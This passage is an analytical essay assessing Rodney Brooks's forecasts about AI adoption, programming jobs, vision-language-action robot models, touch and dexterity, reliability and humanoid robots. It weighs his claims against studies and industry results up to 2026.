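His example for the first line is steam power. Mine owners began using steam pumps at scale in 1712. More than fifty years later, a far more efficient engine let factories move away from rivers, and by about 1838 steamships could carry enough coal to cross an ocean with a profitable cargo. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and made it possible to generate electricity over wide areas. Around 1900, steam stopped being the best answer to new problems. It lost the competition to power cars and was no use for aeroplanes. Brooks thinks current machine learning may reach its limits in the same way, but he says "We do not know" when this will happen or how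 far the methods can go.

This is hard to dispute, but it does little to help anyone predict what AI will be able to do by 2030. Steam transformed industry after industry for almost two centuries, and it had remade the economy long before it reached its limits. The second line of the saying should also worry sceptics, since an AI system's failure at a task this year is weak evidence that its successors will fail. Brooks instead takes that line to mean that new technologies need decades of sustained work before they are practical, so researchers should start on successors to today's methods while those methods are still succeeding.

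### How quickly people take up new technology

Brooks's argument about adoption does not depend on progress slowing down. In January 2025 he illustrated it with IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses. The old system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses (Brooks says two billion), fewer than there are people. IPv6 was supposed to replace it by about 2003, after the two had run together for two years. In 2024 IPv4 still carried more than half of internet traffic.

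In Brooks's two medical examples, IBM's forecast for Watson and Hinton's for radiologists both failed, but slow adoption was not the main reason. Watson was much less competent at medicine than its quiz performance had led IBM to expect. Radiologists did adopt deep learning, and Brooks says it helps them see things they would otherwise miss. They kept their jobs because reading scans involves more than the tools could do, including making sense of anomalies. Of Brooks's examples, only IPv6 is a clear case of people failing to adopt something that worked. Switching to it brings little benefit until others have switched too, a handicap that chatbots don't share.

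In August 2026 Brooks set out the argument more fully. He distinguished four time scales and blamed bad predictions on people who jump between them.

| Stage | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks took about sixty years to lead to LLMs |
| Hype spreads | About a year | San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025 and were covered in them by August 2026 |
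| A finished product reaches mass use | Typically 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, and Microsoft adopted its descendant Linux in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

Chatbots have broken the third of these rules. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion, OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Brooks's own explanation of why software can spread fast applies here. Extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and people already had the phones and computers to use them.

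Brooks could reply that he meant firms that re-engineer their business around new software. Someone who asks for a recipe adds as much to a count of weekly users as a company that has rebuilt its customer service, so the count measures use and is very weak evidence of economic effect. His distinction between use and economic effect is sound, but fifty years looks too long even for container shipping, one of his own examples. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and containers dominated trade between rich countries within about thirty years.

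### Four claims about programming

If slow adoption protects jobs, programmers should have the least protection. They like trying new tools, their work is already on a computer, and they can test much of an AI system's output automatically. People who argue about their future often mix up four claims:

1. AI can write good code.
2. AI does most coding tasks.
3. Firms need fewer programmers.
4. Programming disappears as a job.

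None of these guarantees the next. Brooks denied the fourth in January 2025, in his list of things that "we are not on the verge of". A year later he accepted much of the first, writing that coding assistants no longer gave programmers the kind of trouble ChatGPT had once given him. He also wrote that there had been "real progress" in the field, which he called high impact but narrow.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) supports the first claim. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that quality held up, but code can be clumsy or hard to maintain without anyone reversing it. The developers may also have split their work into smaller requests to meet the target.

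The second claim already looks likely at the leading AI companies. In a July paper, METR (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model increased the lines of code its staff merged eightfold, which is hard to explain unless AI wrote most of them. But METR warns that the amount of code is a poor guide to how much more productive the researchers have become.

Programmers' own impressions are also a poor guide to whether AI speeds up their work. METR showed this in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards,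 they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

The experts in the trial overestimated the tools even just after using them, which is a striking example of what Brooks describes. The result counted against the third claim at the time, since if AI slows programmers down, firms can hardly manage with fewer of them. However, the trial used tools from early 2025, and its result is now out of date.

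METR reported a follow-up experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The experiment probably understated the benefit, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance also suggests that they had come to rely on it.

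More recent estimates are larger but less trustworthy. METR's July paper mentions staff reports of about twofold and fourfold productivity gains, and advises caution about both. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cites its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). This is the best support for Brooks's view that doing a task faster does not quickly change an industry. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and get people to use the result.

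Their study is mainly relevant to the third claim but does not settle it. On these figures, a firm that wanted only as many releases as before could make them with about 23% fewer people (1 − 1/1.3), while a firm with more customers to serve could keep everyone and release more. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether people want more software. A lack of demand for more stopped the iPod's growth, and the download figures weakly suggest that demand for software is limited too.

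The third claim looks strongest for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, many of them outside programming, was 19% below that of their peers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, used payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of that fall. But firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so if they needed fewer programmers, one would expect to see a gap among the young first.

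Official figures bear on both the third and fourth claims. In the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* it published in 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, and about 1.69 million software developers, who also design systems. It expected the number of programmers to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034 and the number of developers to grow by 16%. The number of programmers was already falling long before LLMs, from about 530,000 in 2000.

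The counts are for 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and the projections may already be out of date. Still, Brooks's denial of the fourth claim has held up for almost two years, while the tools improved far more than he expected. His assurance that tasks would shift but jobs would stay is less comforting to new graduates, because the tasks that have shifted to AI may be the ones firms used to give beginners.

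## Whether language models will produce general-purpose robots

Brooks, who has fifty years' experience in robotics, is even more doubtful that AI will take over physical work. He told TechCrunch that the hard part is control theory and optimisation. If so, a robot could understand an instruction perfectly and still be unable to carry it out.

### Language in the warehouse

Brooks's example of 10,000 orders in two hours is one order every 0.72 seconds. Software has to decide which robot takes which order, in what sequence and by which route, and each choice affects the others because robots get in each other's way. Brooks is right that language would not help here, because the orders are already structured data and turning them into sentences for an LLM would add delay but no information.

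Amazon has since applied the methods behind LLMs to the same kind of problem without using language. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four neural networks that learned from the movements of robots in Amazon's warehouses. The best overall works much like an LLM, but it predicts a robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning, loading or waiting, instead of the next token. It bases each prediction on the robot's recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. It has 97 million adjustable weights and learned from about 5 million robot-hours of data.

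The team tested the networks on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors, and each network predicted the next 60 seconds. The best network's predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, but its estimate of the time robots lost to congestion was off by only 3.4%. A much larger network that processed the floor as an image had a congestion estimate that was off by 187%.

DeepFleet supports Brooks's view that language is the wrong tool for directing a fleet of robots, but it challenges his broader suggestion that generative AI has no place in the job. Amazon calls DeepFleet a generative AI model and says it will make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient, though the paper does not establish that figure. The paper tests how well the networks predict robots' movements under existing software, and leaves choosing better routes for later. It also notes that some of the best recent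 route planners combine learning with conventional search, so the optimisation Brooks had in mind still has a role.

Brooks accepted that spoken instructions might help in eldercare, but he saw no use in telling a single warehouse robot to fetch one item. Amazon evidently sees some use for speech in warehouses. In June 2026 it unveiled a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026) identifies it as an upgraded Proteus. But telling one robot to move out of the way is a different task from scheduling 10,000 orders, and Brooks's own robots have a handlebar that workers can use to move them.

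### How a vision-language-action model works

A more serious challenge to Brooks comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements. Most start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures on the web. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. In use, it works roughly like this:

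1. Software cuts each camera image into small patches, and a vision network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", becomes tokens and then similar lists of numbers.
3. A transformer combines the two, so that the word "cup" becomes linked to the patches that show one.
4. The network outputs a movement of the arm and gripper.
5. Conventional control software turns that movement into motor currents, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

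Models differ mainly in the fourth step. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) writes each movement as eight numbers, the way an LLM writes words. One number determines whether to stop, six give the change in the hand's position and angle, and one sets the gripper. *π0* (2024), from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, starts with random numbers and refines them into a smooth sequence of 50 movements, which can cover one second.

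Training on language and images from the web also helped RT-2 do things its robot training had not taught it. When the researchers asked for something that could serve as an improvised hammer, the robot picked up a rock. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. But the paper reports that web training gave the robot no new physical motions and only let it apply the movements in its robot data to more things.

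Brooks was therefore right that a robot does not learn how to move from language, but he was too dismissive of what it does learn. A robot tidying a kitchen has to know what is rubbish and what belongs in the fridge, and programmers could never list every case. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* raises a similar problem with laundry, which is how anyone could write code to get a robot around "each weird and particular home".

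### The argument about touch

In September 2025, Brooks identified a different main obstacle: robots lack touch, and he thinks neither mathematics nor the data robot companies are collecting will supply it. He wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that approaches to robot hands had been very mathematical and had "just not produced anything like human dexterity", meaning the ability to handle varied objects skilfully with hands, including by touch. This is hard to reconcile with his remark the previous year that the problem was one of mathematics.

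Robot companies hope to repeat the success of "end-to-end" learning, in which a network learns a whole task from examples with little help from hand-written rules. Brooks replies that in the method's three great successes, engineers carefully prepared the data first.

| Data | What engineers do before or around the learning | Where the knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measure the frequencies in each | Telephone networks |
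| Images | Arrange pixels in a grid and make the network look for the same patterns everywhere | Cameras, and research on the brains of cats and monkeys |
| Text | Split it into about 50,000 kinds of token and represent each by a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) | Writing |
| Touch | Nothing comparable | No established way to record, send or replay it |

Brooks's point about preparation is the weaker part of this argument. Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020 and many VLAs use, drop much of the built-in structure he describes and learn it from data instead. GPT-type models also learn the lists of numbers that represent tokens, along with everything else. Engineers have been doing less of this preparation as datasets grow, as believers in end-to-end learning would predict. Brooks's point about recording is much stronger, because a network cannot learn from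 touch data that nobody has collected.

Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, planned to teach them from first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla had its workers record chores with five cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks. Video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip.

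Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, records what the robot itself does, but Brooks thinks it has similar gaps. He quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, who points out that operators usually cannot feel forces at the robot's wrists or touch through its fingers, and can do little more with its hand than open and close it. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to 1 to 3 centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold towels, which may be why robot companies demonstrate that task so often.

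Brooks also thinks that companies may be teaching robots the wrong thing. Their systems learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's immediate action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) first generates a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movements for it. This use of language supplies some of the planning that Brooks says is missing, but the system still doesn't use touch.

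### Whether robots need to feel as people do

Brooks cites research on people as evidence that touch is important. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long.

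This shows that people rely on touch, but not that robots must. The numbed woman still lit the match. In a comment on Brooks's essay, a manipulation researcher who signed as Oliver pointed out that she had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find another way. He expected that with practice she would do almost as well as before. He added that his own group's soft robot hand could handle objects robustly without any sensing, because its flexible material adapts to their shape. Oliver still agreed with Brooks's overall view of humanoids.

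Another commenter mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. This is a better argument for touch than the match, because no camera outside the bag can help. But the task matters mainly to a robot that has to do everything a person can, since a useful household robot could tip the bag out instead.

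When a third commenter suggested that other sensors could replace touch, Brooks said that he was "not arguing against any of those solutions". He objected to the plan to use ordinary cameras alone, a narrower claim than the essay's title. By January 2026 he had narrowed it slightly further, writing that purely visual training might work for suction grippers, which need little delicate control. He also conceded that his argument against using learning at all might be wrong, though he remained confident that companies had the wrong data and the wrong goal.

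### What robots have learned without touch

Holson's proposed humanoid "Olympics" is a good test of Brooks's claim. It consists of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do, with bronze, silver and gold versions of five kinds of challenge. Brooks cited two of the tasks as examples of what robots could not do: cleaning peanut butter off their own hands, and hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out.

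Three months later Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 2025). The company had trained its latest model further on some of Holson's tasks, and its robots washed a greasy pan, used a key and made a peanut butter sandwich. The robots had two-fingered grippers and cameras but no sense of touch. They could not attempt the dress shirt task because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. On average they succeeded in about half of their attempts.

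That success rate is poor for a product but striking for machines that Brooks thought had the wrong data. When the company started from an ordinary vision-language model and skipped its own earlier robot training, the model completed none of the tasks. Language and pictures were evidently not enough, as Brooks had said, but more robot data of the kind he dismisses made the difference.

Google DeepMind had reported similar abilities in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). After extra training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task, its robot succeeded 79% of the time across six long tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunchbox. Both companies trained for particular tasks, so in Brooks's terms these results are evidence of performance more than of wide competence. They do not show that a robot could do a new task of similar difficulty without help.

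Research on scaling gives a better idea of whether competence will follow. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that robots coped better with new places and objects when they had trained with a wider variety of both, but that more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two simple tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that its model GEN-0 had learned from 270,000 hours of physical manipulation, and that the model's prediction errors fell steadily as the data grew.

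Both studies describe a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts errors by the same proportion, so early gains take far less data than later ones. If ten times as much data halved a robot's failure rate, cutting failures from 10% to 0.1% would take between six and seven halvings, or more than four million times as much data. Real robots may improve faster, especially if they also learn from their own mistakes, but scaling alone could leave them well short of the reliability that customers want.

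### Ten years for each nine

Reliability is the subject of Brooks's third law of robotics. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, holds that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. Each further "nine" takes another ten years. For a household robot that does 50 tasks a day, the consequences would be:

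| Success rate | Failures | Earliest date, counting from a demonstration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 a day | 2025 |
| 99.9% | One every 20 days | 2035 |
| 99.99% | One every 200 days | 2045 |
| 99.999% | One every five and a half years | 2055 |

The law is a rule of thumb from Brooks's career, and he offers no dataset to support it. Self-driving cars fit it fairly well. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and about a decade later Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers around San Francisco with remote help. Amazon's experience with Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robot arms, also shows that a launch may not lead to lasting use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced the system in October 2025, but according to a note added to the page the following February, Amazon no longer uses it.

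However, the reliability a robot needs depends on what happens when it fails. A robot that drops an old person once in 10,000 lifts is intolerable, while one that drops one sock in 20 may be acceptable. Brooks should know this from iRobot, which he co-founded and which has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes, even though many owners have had to free one from a cable.

Brooks's first law is that people judge what a robot can do by how it looks. A Roomba looks as if it can only clean floors, and that is accurate. A humanoid leads people to expect everything a person can do, much as fluent writing leads them to expect too much of an LLM. This is a good explanation of why humanoids attract investors and may disappoint customers, but it isn't evidence about what engineers can build. Figure also has a practical reason for using the human shape, since a robot with a body like ours can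 learn more directly from video of people.

### What a humanoid costs

Some investors expect humanoids to fall in price as computing did. In May 2025 Brooks compared how far engineers could scale down circuits and robots. They had halved the current in circuits about 22 times, reducing it by a factor of roughly four million, but a robot has to lift real objects. He thought today's robots might "perhaps, just perhaps" be four times as large as they need to be, which allows only two halvings.

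The physics is sound, but the economic conclusion matters less than it seems. In late 2025 the company 1X offered its household humanoid, Neo, for $20,000. If such a robot worked for 20,000 hours, it would cost $1 an hour before repairs, electricity and any remote staff. Brooks's fourfold reduction would cut that to 25 cents. A working life of 20,000 hours is optimistic for a machine that walks, although one of Rethink Robotics' stationary Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory. Even $1 an hour is far below wages in rich countries, so the difficulty is getting a humanoid to do a person's job unaided rather than making it cheaper.

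### Humanoids at work

In January 2026 Brooks listed a dozen objections to the promises of humanoid companies, the first being that their robots "have not demonstrated any practical work". That claim was too strong. Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina during 2025, and Agility Robotics reported that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. But each company's robots were doing one repetitive job in a controlled space, as industrial robots have done for sixty years.

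Several of Brooks's other objections are harder to answer. He wrote that the robots' batteries lasted minutes, that they could not get up after a fall, and that every object-handling demonstration he had seen in person relied on people controlling the robots remotely. Companies planning to put humanoids in homes also intended to have staff operate them remotely. Some people in the industry shared his doubts that humanoids were ready. Brooks quotes Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, who told the Wall Street Journal that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

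Walking is a separate problem from dexterity. Today's humanoids stay upright by putting large amounts of energy into their legs, and that energy is released if they fall. In the dexterity essay, Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and concludes that it needs at least eight times the energy. Its fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the mass also drops from twice the height. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

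A commenter who evidently worked on Digit replied that companies can keep humanoids in separate work areas, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter gave 24 months, or until about autumn 2027, as a conservative estimate for a version that could safely work outside those areas. Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative "until they are not".

### How Brooks graded his robot predictions

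Brooks's 2018 predictions about robots have scored well under his rules, largely because robots have progressed more slowly than he hoped. He predicted that a laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, but no earlier than 2025. By January 2026 he knew of no such demonstration and doubted that he would see one this decade.

In July, Brooks settled two of his robot predictions early, one on parcel delivery and the other on physical help for elderly people. He had dated both "no earlier than 2028", and he reasoned that eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He is very likely to be right, since to prove him wrong a company would have to go from no solid demonstration to a working product in a year and a half. But he would have lost nothing by waiting, and a forecaster who wants to be held to his dates should wait until they pass. He also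 admits that he had been "way too optimistic" in expecting governments and other funders to pay for the research that an ageing population needs.

Brooks's treatment of a third prediction is more questionable. He had said that a laboratory robot able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, would appear no earlier than 2026. In January he found that nobody had demonstrated one, but he excluded small four-legged robots because he considered them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful. His original prediction required only that the robot get around the home. Four-legged robots that climb stairs come closer to meeting that requirement than he allows, and if one had been shown to meet it before 2026, his prediction would have been too pessimistic.

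Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040. He reports good progress with suction grippers but very little with jointed fingers, and he now thinks special-purpose hands may be the better business. He also expects successful "humanoids" to acquire wheels, simple grippers and sometimes a third arm while keeping the name. Physical Intelligence already uses wheeled robots with two arms and simple grippers. If such a machine were cleaning ordinary kitchens by 2036, it would fit Brooks's prediction about shape, though his critics could point out that it had learned the job from the data he called wrong.
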